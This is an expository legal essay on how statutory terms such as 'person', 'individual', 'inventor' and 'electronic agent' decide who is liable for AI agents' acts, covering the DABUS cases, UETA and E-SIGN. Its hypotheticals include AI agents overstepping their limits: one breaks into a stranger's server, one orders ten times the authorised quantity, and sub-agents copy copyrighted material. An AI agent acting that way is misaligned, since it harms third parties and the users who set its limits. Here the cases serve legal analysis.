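# How legal definitions of person, individual, agent and signer decide who answers for AI agents

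## Who counts as a person in a statute

Statutes use general words to assign duties, rights and penalties. A "person" must pay a tax, an "individual" may claim a benefit, and "whoever" breaks into a computer commits a crime. Legislators chose most of these words when only humans, and organisations run by humans, could do such things, so they seldom had to consider what else the words might cover. That question is now hard to avoid because of AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal over several steps without a human approving each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines "AI agent" in nearly the same way and extends the term to drones, vehicles and robots.

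Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to keep its stockroom full. Overnight the agent orders forty sacks of flour from a wholesaler, signs the wholesaler's terms in the bakery's name and, while looking for a cheaper supplier, gets into a stranger's server and corrupts the records there. Nobody at the bakery sees any of this until morning. Whether the bakery owes for the flour depends partly on what "person" means in a statute about electronic contracts. Whether the signature is valid depends on who can sign. For the damage to the stranger's server, the relevant words are likely to be "whoever" and "intentionally", and it is far from obvious that anyone fits both.

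### "Person" and "individual"

The Dictionary Act, which opens the U.S. Code (2016), defines some everyday words for all Acts of Congress, "unless the context indicates otherwise". Under it, "person" covers corporations, companies, joint stock companies, associations, firms, partnerships and societies "as well as individuals", and so does "whoever", the word with which many criminal statutes begin. This definition is an interpretive default, the meaning a court gives a word when the statute does not settle it.

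Contract law is mostly state law, and the states' common source for the definition of "person" is a model statute, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. UETA's definition covers individuals, corporations, trusts, estates, partnerships, limited liability companies, associations, joint ventures, government bodies and "any other legal or commercial entity". States change little when they enact it. For example, the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* replaces "governmental agency" with "public body" and keeps the rest of the list.

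Both lists are open-ended. The Dictionary Act uses the verb "include", which leaves room for entities that Congress did not name, and the UETA list has a catch-all. Courts treat limited liability companies as persons, for example, though the federal list omits them. A program is harder to include, because everything on either list is a human, a body of humans or a fund of property that a human looks after. UETA's drafters also deliberately excluded programs that act without human review. They gave such programs a separate term, "electronic agent", and classed them in the official comment as machines and tools.

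Congress has written nothing comparable into the Dictionary Act, so the argument there is weaker and rests on how the rest of the law treats software. A legal person is anyone or anything, including a company, that the law allows to hold rights and duties and to sue or be sued. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems are not currently legal persons. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes them as property, with no rights or duties. A court that read "person" to cover a program would have nobody it could order to pay.

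"Individual" is narrower than "person". The leading case is *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), brought by the relatives of Azzam Rahim, a naturalised US citizen. According to the complaint, Palestinian Authority intelligence officers arrested Rahim in 1995 while he was visiting the West Bank, took him to a prison in Jericho, tortured him and killed him. His relatives sued the Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows a suit against "an individual" who tortures under the authority of a foreign nation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal because it held that an individual is a natural person (a human being), and neither defendant was one.

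Justice Sotomayor started from everyday speech, in which nobody calls an organisation an individual. She also relied on the Dictionary Act, where the phrase "as well as individuals" distinguishes individuals from the artificial entities listed before them. The torture statute uses "individual" five times in one sentence, four of them to refer to the victim. Only a human can be a victim of torture, and it would be odd for Congress to have given the word a different meaning the fifth time.

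Congress can extend "individual" beyond humans if it gives some indication that it has done so, and one tax provision does this expressly. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Court read the word more widely because limiting it to humans led to an absurd result. Justice Breyer, concurring in *Mohamad*, thought the word too ambiguous to decide the case alone and relied on the drafting history, in which a House committee had replaced "person" with "individuals" to exclude corporations. Still, "individual" is a fairly dependable word for a legislature that wants to cover only humans. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit also read it to mean only humans when it held that an AI system could not be an inventor.

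### When context beats the default

"Person" in a statute can mean only "individual" if the surrounding text points that way. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony, Unit II Men's Advisory Council* (1993), a council of prison inmates wanted to sue over the end of free tobacco for poor prisoners. It relied on a statute that lets a "person" who cannot afford court fees sue without prepaying them. The council was an association, which the Dictionary Act includes in its definition of "person", but the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that "person" in the fee statute covered only individuals.

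Justice Souter read "context" narrowly, as the text around the word and the text of related statutes, excluding legislative history. He read "indicates" more generously. It is a weaker word than "requires", so judges can drop the default definition even when applying it would not be absurd. Most of the contextual evidence concerned things that an association cannot do or be. It cannot appear in federal court without a lawyer, it is not "poor" in the ordinary sense, and it cannot swear the affidavit that the statute requires. Congress had also supplied no way to measure an association's inability to pay. Justice Thomas, writing for the dissenters, thought much of this was policy that courts should not decide. In his view, it should have been enough that an association can sue, swear through an officer and run out of money.

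Context can also support the broad reading of "person" when a statute's wording points strongly the other way. Souter had to account for *Wilson v. Omaha Tribe* (1979), in which the Court had applied a burden of proof on a "white person" to corporations, which have no race. The statute protected Indian land from squatters, and a squatter could otherwise have escaped the burden by incorporating. People could similarly try to shed a duty by handing the job to a program. A court that cares about the statute's purpose does better to hold whoever runs the program responsible than to count the program as a "person", because a program, unlike a corporation, has nothing to pay with.

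### Three jobs for one word

Lawmakers use a word like "person" for three different jobs, and leaving software out has a different effect in each.

In some statutes, who counts as a person determines who may perform an act, such as swearing an oath, signing a deed or inventing something. If software is excluded, its act has no legal effect unless some rule treats the act as a human's or a company's. The affidavit in *Rowland* is an example, because a corporation cannot swear one. A paper that purports to be a corporation's affidavit is void, though courts have often accepted an officer's oath on its behalf. The party that wanted the act to count must find a human to perform it or go without the fee waiver or the patent, and nobody escapes liability this way.

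In other statutes, the word "person" determines who may be sued or punished. Excluding software removes a defendant that would not be worth pursuing, since a program owns nothing and cannot be imprisoned. Souter saw a milder version of this problem with organisations, which a court can fine for perjury but cannot imprison. He considered prosecuting the officer who lied only a "second-best" solution. With software, the only solution is to pursue the people and companies behind it. Mukherjee and Chang draw a comparison with animals, where the victim sues the owner or keeper, never the dog. That works well if the rule covers owners and keepers, but if it covers only whoever committed the act, excluding software leaves nobody liable.

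The hardest cases concern whose state of mind counts. Fraud and some other offences require scienter, a guilty state of mind that usually means intent or recklessness. In *United States v. A & P Trucking Co.* (1958), which Souter discussed, one statute punished "whoever" knowingly broke the rules on carrying dangerous goods, and the Court held that a partnership could be guilty. A partnership has no mind, but a prosecutor can try to show that its partners or drivers had the required knowledge. An AI agent may act without any human knowing what it is doing. If the program also cannot have intent in the legal sense, no defendant can have committed the offence, however bad the damage.

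Kolt and colleagues note that intent and *mens rea*, the guilty mind of criminal law, do not necessarily suit AI systems. They also point to two recent statutes on the most capable AI models, one from California and one from New York, that describe dangerous conduct by a model as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if "committed by a human". This wording lets legislators regulate the danger without deciding whether a model can commit a crime.

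### Attribution without personhood

Attribution means treating an act, a statement or a state of mind as that of a particular legal person. It is the main reason courts have so far managed without treating software as a legal person. To bind the bakery to its order, a court needs a legal person to whom it can attribute the order, but the software in between needs no legal status.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which a party may prove in any manner. The drafters' comment attributes a purchase order to the buyer whether the buyer types the buyer's name on an e-mailed order, an authorised employee types it, or the buyer's computer, programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level, sends an order with the name on it. The drafters conceded that the rule might look obvious, but they wanted to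 ensure that nobody would ascribe the record to a machine instead of to "the person operating or programing the machine".

That phrase covers two roles, which different people may fill. The distinction matters little when a firm sets up its own ordering system, but it matters more when one company trains the model, another builds an agent on it, and the bakery only switches the agent on. The bakery is still the natural answer for the flour order, because the order was placed with its computer, in its name and for its stockroom.

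Mukherjee and Chang note that Roman slaves were not legal persons and yet did a lot of business, often with a fund called the *peculium* that the master had entrusted to them. A creditor sued the master. If the master had ordered the deal, the master owed the full amount; if the deal was only part of running the fund, the master owed no more than the fund was worth. Roman law could thus match the master's liability to the authority the master had given, without changing the slave's status.

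A person can also be responsible for the acts of a legal agent. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. An employee who buys flour for the bakery is a legal agent. Despite their names, AI agents and UETA's electronic agents are not legal agents, because they are not persons. The bakery is responsible for what its software does, just as it would be for a fax machine.

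This does little for the stranger with the corrupted server, because UETA covers transactions, which its drafters defined as dealings between two or more persons, and the bakery had no dealings with the stranger. Some other rule has to connect the two. A state of mind is also harder to attribute than an act. A court can treat the order as the bakery's without assuming anything about what the staff knew. But if it treats the bakery as having intended a break-in that nobody there knew about, it assumes what a prosecutor must prove.

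### When nobody answers

A responsibility gap is a harm or obligation for which no legal person meets the law's conditions for answering. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot in principle predict what it will do, so the usual grounds for holding either of them responsible no longer apply. Mukherjee and Chang take up this argument. The Law Commission of England and Wales, a law reform body, prefers the term "liability gaps", which it defines as cases where "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes this definition.

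People use these phrases loosely, often for cases in which somebody is liable but nobody can tell who. The "legal attribution gap" described by Blycha and colleagues is largely of this kind. They argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. This is a serious practical problem, especially when agents from several companies work together. Better records or clearer contracts would ease it, because it is a problem of evidence and of dividing the blame, whereas a true gap would remain even with perfect records.

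Mukherjee and Chang describe a case in which the law may hold no one liable. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates a set of smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. None of the programs can be a defendant. The user's request was lawful and general, and too remote from the copying for direct liability. Contributory liability requires specific knowledge or wilful blindness, and a general instruction is evidence of neither. Vicarious liability, which holds one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, requires the right and ability to supervise, and the agents ran on their own. The developer can argue that the product has substantial lawful uses.

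The case is hypothetical, and a good lawyer could contest every step. For example, a user who can stop the agent at any moment has some ability to supervise it. Blycha and colleagues object more broadly that negligence requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its details, and that there are enough published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions that anyone who deploys one ought to expect more. On their view, the agent's unpredictability is part of the risk the deployer took on, and so is no defence. This seems right for negligence, and it considerably weakens Matthias's argument. It does not help under a statute that requires knowledge or intent, because a person can foresee a kind of harm without intending it. True gaps should therefore be most common where the law requires a guilty mind, and rarer where carelessness is enough. Even then, a gap under one statute is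 a gap in the law only if no other statute or common-law claim fills it. The stranger with the corrupted server, for instance, may have no case under a computer crime statute but a decent one in negligence.

A defendant who cannot pay is a separate problem. Rahim's relatives raised it in *Mohamad*, arguing that victims of torture may know which organisation held them but not which officers hurt them, and that officers are more likely than organisations to have no money. The Court heard that only two plaintiffs had ever recovered from a natural person under the Act, one of them after the defendant won a state lottery. The justices acknowledged the concern and left it to Congress. In each such case the torturer was still liable, even if the family received nothing. Compulsory liability insurance can help a victim whose defendant cannot pay, but not a victim with no one to hold liable, because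 the insurer pays only what its customer owes.

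## Inventors: the word "individual" in Thaler v. Vidal

Every US patent application has to name an inventor, even if a company will own the patent. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler and his collaborators have filed test applications around the world to establish that an AI system can be the inventor and that its owner can have the patent. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, ruled on the issue in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

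### The applications

In July 2019 Thaler filed two applications with the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), for a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container". The British versions describe a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency and a container for food or drink. Both US applications named a single inventor, an AI system Thaler had developed called DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science"). In place of the inventor's surname, Thaler wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He maintained that he had contributed nothing to the idea.

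An inventor also has to submit an oath or declaration, so Thaler submitted a statement on DABUS's behalf. He added a document that purported to transfer all of DABUS's rights as inventor to himself. The USPTO told him the applications were incomplete and asked him to identify valid inventors. When he objected, it replied that "a machine does not qualify as an inventor". A federal district court in Virginia upheld the refusal, and in August 2022 three Federal Circuit judges did the same.

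The USPTO never disputed Thaler's account of how the inventions came about, so the courts assumed, without testing it, that DABUS had produced them alone.

### How the court read the Patent Act

Judge Stark relied on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor and saw no need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. Since 2011, 35 U.S.C. § 100(f) has defined an inventor as "the individual" or, for a joint invention, "the individuals collectively" who "invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention". The Act does not define "individual", so the court applied the default from *Mohamad* that the word means a human being unless Congress has indicated otherwise.

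The court found no indication that Congress meant "individual" to cover anything other than a human being, and some evidence that it did not. The section on the inventor's oath requires a statement that the individual "believes himself or herself" to be the original inventor. The court thought Congress would have added "itself" if it had meant to allow non-human inventors. The judges did not decide whether an AI system can form the belief the oath requires, but they noted that nothing in the record showed that it could, and that Thaler had made the required statements himself.

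These two points would be weak on their own. Congress may have written "himself or herself" in 2011 because nobody there was thinking about software. But the default meaning of "individual" already favoured the USPTO, so Thaler needed evidence that Congress had intended a wider meaning, and Congress's silence about machines was not evidence of that.

Thaler looked for that evidence elsewhere in the Act. Section 101 uses a broad word, allowing "whoever" invents something new and useful to obtain a patent. The court answered that § 101 makes the patent subject to the Act's other requirements, including the definition of an inventor. Section 271 also uses "whoever" for those who infringe patents, and there it includes corporations. The court saw nothing odd in a company being able to infringe a patent but not to be an inventor. Thaler also relied on § 103, under which how an invention was made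 does not count against its patentability. The court replied that § 103 concerns whether an invention is too obvious to patent. It allows for inventions that come out of routine testing, but it does not determine who may be an inventor.

Two older Federal Circuit decisions had held that inventors must be natural persons. Those cases concerned corporations and states, and a critic could distinguish them because a corporation invents through its staff, so there is always a human to name, whereas on Thaler's account there was none. The court answered that its earlier reasoning had not depended on the collective nature of institutions. That answers the objection to relying on the precedents, but it does not explain why the law should treat the two situations alike. On its approach, the court did not have to explain this, because it considered the text unambiguous.

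For the same reason, the court spent little time on policy. Thaler argued that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure. The court called this speculative and without basis in the Act or the record. He also invoked Congress's constitutional power to promote "the progress of science and the useful arts", but that power does not oblige Congress to grant patents to everyone. South Africa had granted patents with DABUS as the inventor, but the court observed that the South African patent office had not been interpreting the US statute.

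Earlier decisions on DABUS, at the USPTO and abroad, asked who "conceives" an invention and concluded that only a human mind can, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) pointed out. The Federal Circuit took a simpler approach and did not discuss conception. Its decision determines what kind of thing an inventor must be, but not how much of the inventing the human must do. The court expressly declined to decide whether humans can patent inventions they make with the assistance of AI, which is by far the more common case.

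### Inventions made with AI help

The USPTO first addressed AI-assisted inventions in guidance of February 2024. It borrowed the test from *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998) that courts use to decide who counts as a joint inventor. Under the *Pannu* factors, each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, make a contribution that is not trivial compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already known. The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that by measuring a human's share this way, the USPTO was treating the AI as an unnamed joint inventor.

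The guidance now in force is the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), published on 28 November 2025, which rescinded the earlier version entirely. The USPTO reasoned that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. A human who works only with an AI therefore has no joint inventor to be compared with, and the *Pannu* factors apply only where several humans are involved. The test for a single human is conception, meaning the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be so clear that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research or experiment. The USPTO treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they "generate ideas".

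The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration, since both versions draw on the same Federal Circuit precedents. They expect examiners to apply those precedents more flexibly and to be more inclined to grant patents. As written, though, the 2025 test looks harder for a person working alone, because it requires that person to come up with the whole idea rather than make a significant contribution, as the 2024 guidance required.

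In practice, examiners will seldom apply the inventorship requirement. The USPTO presumes that the named inventors are the true ones, but it instructs examiners to reject an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. Platt, in *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions*, complains that the office will handle questions of inventorship "basically by ignoring them", which leaves the courts to examine inventorship if somebody later challenges the patent.

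It is also unclear whether someone who asks an AI for a solution and completely understands its answer is an inventor. The USPTO asks at one point whether the human "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", and on a literal reading this person did. But conception is the *formation* of the idea, and reading an idea on a screen hardly seems like forming it. If understanding the output were enough, Thaler could probably have qualified by studying what DABUS produced, since he claimed that any skilled person could have built the inventions from it.

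The US law firm Nixon Peabody has warned that a person's claim to have directed an AI's work depends on how specific their instructions were, according to *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單*, published by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in November 2026. A researcher who gives an AI the genetic data of patients with a particular cancer and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions has a fair claim. One who asks it to find possible treatments in all available cancer data also needs to show creative selection or testing afterwards. The article notes that the US patent office's guidance does not bind the courts and that judges have not yet ruled on its approach.

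### "Author" and "deviser"

Thaler also brought a copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2025. He had listed a system called the Creativity Machine as the sole author of a picture and himself as its owner. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Millett inferred the meaning from the rest of the Act. A copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property. The copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children. A transfer needs the owner's signature. The Act treats machines as tools that have owners and need repair.

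The court added that none of these features is essential. An author may be childless, and married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights. The court reasoned that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. This is a reasonable way to read a statute, but the court needed many pages to reach the result that the Federal Circuit reached almost at once from the word "individual."

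Judge Millett also relied on the definition of a joint work, which requires authors to intend that their contributions be merged. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," she wrote. The Federal Circuit had avoided any such statement about belief. She used the remark to support a point about wording and did not base it on evidence about any particular system. But a judge who accepted it in a case requiring scienter would have to find the guilty intent in a human or a company.

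Thaler's second argument was that the machine was in effect his employee. Under the rules on works made for hire, an employer is "considered the author" of what an employee creates, which is how corporations come to hold copyrights as authors. The court held that the rule passes on the rights in a work that a human has created, so it does not apply when no human created the work. Finally, Thaler argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The court did not consider this argument because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but the refusal is not a ruling on what "author" means.

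The UK's Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser of the invention", also without using the word "individual". In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that a deviser must be a natural person. Lord Kitchin relied mainly on the structure of the Act, which allows a patent to be granted to the inventor, someone with a prior right to the invention (such as the inventor's employer), or a successor to either, "and to no other person". Everyone on this list claims through an inventor, so nobody can claim a patent if there is no inventor.

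The British court also considered Thaler's ownership of the machine, which the Federal Circuit had not discussed. Thaler argued that because he owned DABUS, he owned what it produced, by analogy with the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a thing can also own what comes from it. The court rejected the analogy because an invention is not tangible property, and because the argument assumed that DABUS could be an inventor. One judge in the court below, Lord Justice Birss, agreed that a machine could not be an inventor but would have let the applications proceed, since Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor to be and the patent office had no duty to check whether his claim was good.

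### Naming a human or going without

In all three cases the court excluded the machine as inventor and named no human in its place. Contracts work differently. If the bakery's AI agent orders flour overnight, the rules on attribution make the order the bakery's, but no equivalent rule makes the bakery the inventor of a better oven that the agent designs with no human contribution. The bakery therefore cannot stop competitors from copying the oven once they learn how it works. This loss falls on the bakery itself, so no responsibility gap arises.

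The bakery could keep the design secret, have an employee improve it enough to become an inventor of the improved version, or name an employee who did not invent anything. The UK Supreme Court acknowledged that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Managing IP's *UK Supreme Court wrestles with inventorship at DABUS showdown* reports that Lord Kitchin repeatedly asked at the hearing why Thaler had not claimed this. Thaler's counsel, Ryan Abbott, replied that it would have been dishonest because Thaler had not devised the technology.

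The present rules therefore favour applicants who are less candid than Thaler, because the USPTO rejects any application that names an AI as the inventor but presumes that a named employee is the true inventor. The owner could still lose the patent later, if it sues a competitor and the competitor asks for records of how the invention was made.

A recent decision has made that danger more serious. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, decided on 2 April 2026, the Federal Circuit considered railing patents that left out one of the inventors. The law allows an owner to correct such a mistake, but only after everyone concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard. The owner could not find the missing inventor, and the court held that patents with the wrong inventors are invalid if nobody can lawfully correct them. *Who Invented That?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, applies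 this ruling to a patent that names a human although an AI conceived the whole invention. Such a patent would appear to be invalid and impossible to correct, because no human invented it and the law does not allow an AI to be named as the inventor.

商傳媒 reports a more alarming inference, that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including the claims that humans conceived. (A patent's claims are the numbered statements of what it protects.) This inference seems less well supported, because *Fortress Iron* concerned a human inventor whose name was missing. If an employee conceived the first claim and an AI conceived the second, the employee is an inventor and no human is missing from the list. A court might well invalidate only the second claim.

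An employee falsely named as the inventor must personally declare that they believe they are the original inventor, and in the United States a wilfully false declaration is a crime.

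## Contracts made by software: electronic agents in US law

A contract can bind both sides even if no human has seen it, whereas a patent needs a human inventor. UETA and its federal counterpart, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN), make such contracts possible. E-SIGN applies to interstate and foreign commerce, but Proskauer explains that it generally gives way to UETA in states that have enacted UETA. E-SIGN therefore matters most in New York, which has not enacted UETA and whose own electronic signature statute does not mention electronic agents.

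These statutes were written with automated ordering systems and web shops in mind. To see how the rules apply to an AI agent, suppose a teacher tells one to buy ten folding chairs for under $200. The agent finds a retailer that sells them for $18 each, orders 100, and charges $1,800 to the teacher's card. The retailer's website accepts the order automatically, and the teacher learns of the order when the chairs arrive.

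### How a contract forms with nobody looking

Section 2(6) of UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated tool used independently to start an action or respond to electronic messages or performances, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". E-SIGN's definition is nearly identical, but only human involvement "at the time of the action or response" matters. Neither definition depends on how the program works. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks E-SIGN's wording is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Proskauer and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in *From Chatbot to Checkout*, lean toward the same view of UETA's wording.

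Section 14 of UETA covers automated transactions, in which at least one side has nobody reviewing the records in the ordinary course. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, for example when the human clicks a button knowing the program will complete the sale. In both cases, ordinary contract law determines the terms.

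Section 14 removes the objection that an exchange between programs can't be a contract because nobody agreed to it. It does not make every such exchange a contract. In this case, the objection would be that the teacher never agreed to buy 100 chairs and nobody at the retailer agreed to anything. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws answered in its official comment that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

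That answer suits the drafters' example, in which a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier's computer within preset limits. Somebody at the carmaker chose the limits, so each order carries out an earlier human decision. Proskauer doubts that the answer suits AI agents as well, because the company that programs an agent and the agent's user may have different interests. A developer could build an agent that favours a preferred shop over better offers elsewhere. In the chair case, neither the developer nor the teacher intended an order for 100. But courts generally judge agreement by what each side's words and conduct reasonably convey to the other, and the retailer received what looked like a genuine order for 100 chairs with valid payment.

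### "Legally attributable to the person to be bound"

Under E-SIGN's rule on electronic agents, 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), a court may not deny legal effect to a contract "solely because" electronic agents took part in forming, creating or delivering it, as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Congress did not define "legally attributable" in E-SIGN. The statute has no test for when a program's act is attributable to somebody, for choosing between the user and the developer, or for whether an act that breaks the user's instructions still counts as the user's. Under § 7001(b) of the U.S. Code (2011), E-SIGN does not affect other rules about people's rights and obligations, apart from requirements that a record be written, signed or on paper. A court therefore has to look for the test elsewhere, usually in state law.

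Section 9 of UETA goes only a little further. It attributes a record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comment states that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, which it calls a tool, and the preface to UETA states that such machines bind whoever uses them. On that view, the order for 100 chairs is the teacher's. However, courts treat the preface and comments as guidance, not as part of the statute, and the same comment states that section 9 does not change the existing law of attribution.

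The teacher could point out that the drafters' main example was a computer that orders stock "within particular parameters", but her agent ignored the limits she had set on number and price. The retailer would reply that it never saw those limits, and that a buyer whose ordinary ordering software malfunctions is also bound by the order. The retailer probably has the better argument. The teacher's position would be stronger if a hacker had placed the order, because the order would not have been her act.

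The drafters made users responsible because they reasoned that a tool "has no independent volition of its own", but they suspected that this might not always be true. In 1999 they wrote that artificial intelligence might, within the Act's useful life, produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison on computers that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They suggested that courts could interpret "electronic agent" accordingly if such programs appeared.

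The comment does not make clear what this would mean for users. A court could read the definition widely, so that programs that learn still count as their users' tools. Or a user could argue that a program with a will of its own is no longer a tool, so the reason for holding the user responsible no longer applies. Proskauer notes that UETA does not provide for an AI tool with an intent of its own. The wide reading better fits the Act's purpose, which is to remove barriers to electronic trade. If the program were not the teacher's tool, the retailer's contract would have no other party, because the program is not a legal person.

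Even if the order is attributed to the teacher, she may not be bound by it. Under section 9(b), the effect of an attributed record depends on the context and surrounding circumstances, including any agreement between the parties. She can accept that the order was hers and still argue that an error releases her from it.

### The error rule

Section 10(2) of UETA lets an individual in an automated transaction avoid the effect of an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another ..." if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly tell the other party about it and say that they did not intend to be bound. They must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, and must not have used or benefited from them. The parties cannot contract out of this rule.

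The drafters were thinking of somebody who types 1,000 when they mean 100. They wanted to encourage businesses to add safeguards such as a confirmation screen, and the rule no longer applies to a business that does. If the teacher had typed 100 instead of 10 on a website with no such screen, section 10(2) would protect her.

But the teacher asked for ten, and her AI agent ordered 100. This does not look like an error "made by the individual", and the official comment confirms that the rule is limited to human error. The drafters call an error caused by the electronic agent a "system error". Section 10(1) may apply to such an error, but only if the parties had agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and one of them failed to follow it. A teacher and a furniture shop are unlikely to have such an agreement. If section 10(1) does not apply, section 10(3) refers the dispute to the parties'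 contract and the general law, including the law of mistake.

| What goes wrong | Who makes the error | Rule that probably applies |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher types 100 on the retailer's website | The teacher, dealing with the retailer's program | Section 10(2), if the site gave no chance to correct it |
| The teacher tells her AI agent 100 when she means ten | The teacher, dealing with her own agent | Law of mistake |
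| The teacher says ten and her AI agent orders 100 | The AI agent | Law of mistake |
| The AI agent orders ten and the retailer's system changes it to 100 | The retailer's system | Section 10(1) if the parties agreed on a procedure, otherwise the law of mistake |

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule more broadly. It suggests that individuals may avoid purchases made by AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, "even if the user made the error". According to the drafters' comment, however, section 10(2) covers only errors made by the user.

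Even on the generous reading, the retailer could claim that it had provided an opportunity to correct the error if its website displayed "100 chairs, $1,800" and asked for confirmation, which the AI agent gave. The teacher could answer that the drafters described a confirmation screen as something shown to the individual, and that she never saw one. The wording of the section does not settle whether a screen shown only to the agent is enough. A business buyer, such as the bakery whose agent orders flour overnight, faces a further difficulty because section 10(2) gives the right to an "individual".

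Small differences between the states' versions could also matter. Arizona's *Effect of change or error* keeps the model wording. Nevada's section of the same name omits "by the individual", and so covers any error "made in dealing with" another person's electronic agent, arguably including an AI agent's error at the retailer's online checkout. Vermont's version (2019) adds errors "on the part of the individual", which a court might stretch to include an error by the individual's tool. Maine's version refers to the electronic agent "of a person" instead of "another person", which might help a teacher who gave her own agent the wrong number.

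These variations seem to reflect drafting style more than policy, and UETA requires courts to aim for uniformity among the states. Still, Nevada's wording gives a user a real argument, because a court would only have to apply the statute as written to accept it.

### Mistake and authority

In most states, then, the teacher has to rely on the common law of mistake. UETA's drafters refer to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law. Under its rules, a party who alone was mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract can avoid it if three conditions are met. The mistake must make the bargain materially worse for that party, and that party must not bear the risk of the mistake. Third, the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

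The teacher was mistaken, since she believed her agent was buying ten chairs, and paying ten times as much is plainly material. The other conditions are harder to meet. Schools and village halls buy folding chairs by the hundred, so the retailer had little reason to suspect an error. A court may also decide that someone who lets a program spend money unattended takes the risk that it will spend too much. Her best hope is to notice the order before the retailer ships it, because courts are more willing to release a mistaken party when the other side has lost nothing.

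Some disappointing purchases are hardly mistakes. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for a New York hotel room for a conference in lower Manhattan, and the AI tool books a cheaper one in Queens. The booking matches the instruction as given, and the retailer or hotel can fairly say that the instruction was incomplete. In another example, a user tells an AI tool to buy shares in a company that is not publicly traded. The tool invents a stock symbol and buys shares in the real company that uses it. The error is obvious, but the purchase may be difficult to undo because the price will have moved. According to UETA's drafters, section 10(2) gives no right to avoid a transaction if what the individual received has changed in value before it can be returned.

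The teacher might also argue that her agent had no authority to buy 100 chairs. An AI agent is not a legal agent, because it is not a person, but a court could apply agency law by analogy. Baker McKenzie distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives expressly or by implication, from apparent authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent is authorised. The AI agent's actual authority was limited to ten chairs and $200. But the teacher had given it a working payment card, and the retailer knew of no limit, so a court could well find apparent authority for the whole order.

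This could change if merchants can see the limits. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that let an AI agent send a merchant the limits of its authority to buy. If the teacher's $200 limit had accompanied the order, the retailer could not reasonably have believed that the agent was authorised to spend $1,800. The retailer would also have had reason to know of a mistake, so the disclosed limit would help the teacher under both doctrines.

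Proskauer notes that a human agent who exceeds their authority can be personally liable for the consequences, but an AI tool cannot. If a court held that the teacher was not bound because the software lacked authority, the retailer could sue neither her nor the software on the contract. It would need a claim against the provider, the company that supplies the AI agent. A court that recognizes this is likely to prefer to find the teacher bound.

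### Who should bear the error

Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?*, calls the legal protections for people who let AI make purchases for them "murky". The loss could fall on the user, the provider or the merchant, and there are arguments for each.

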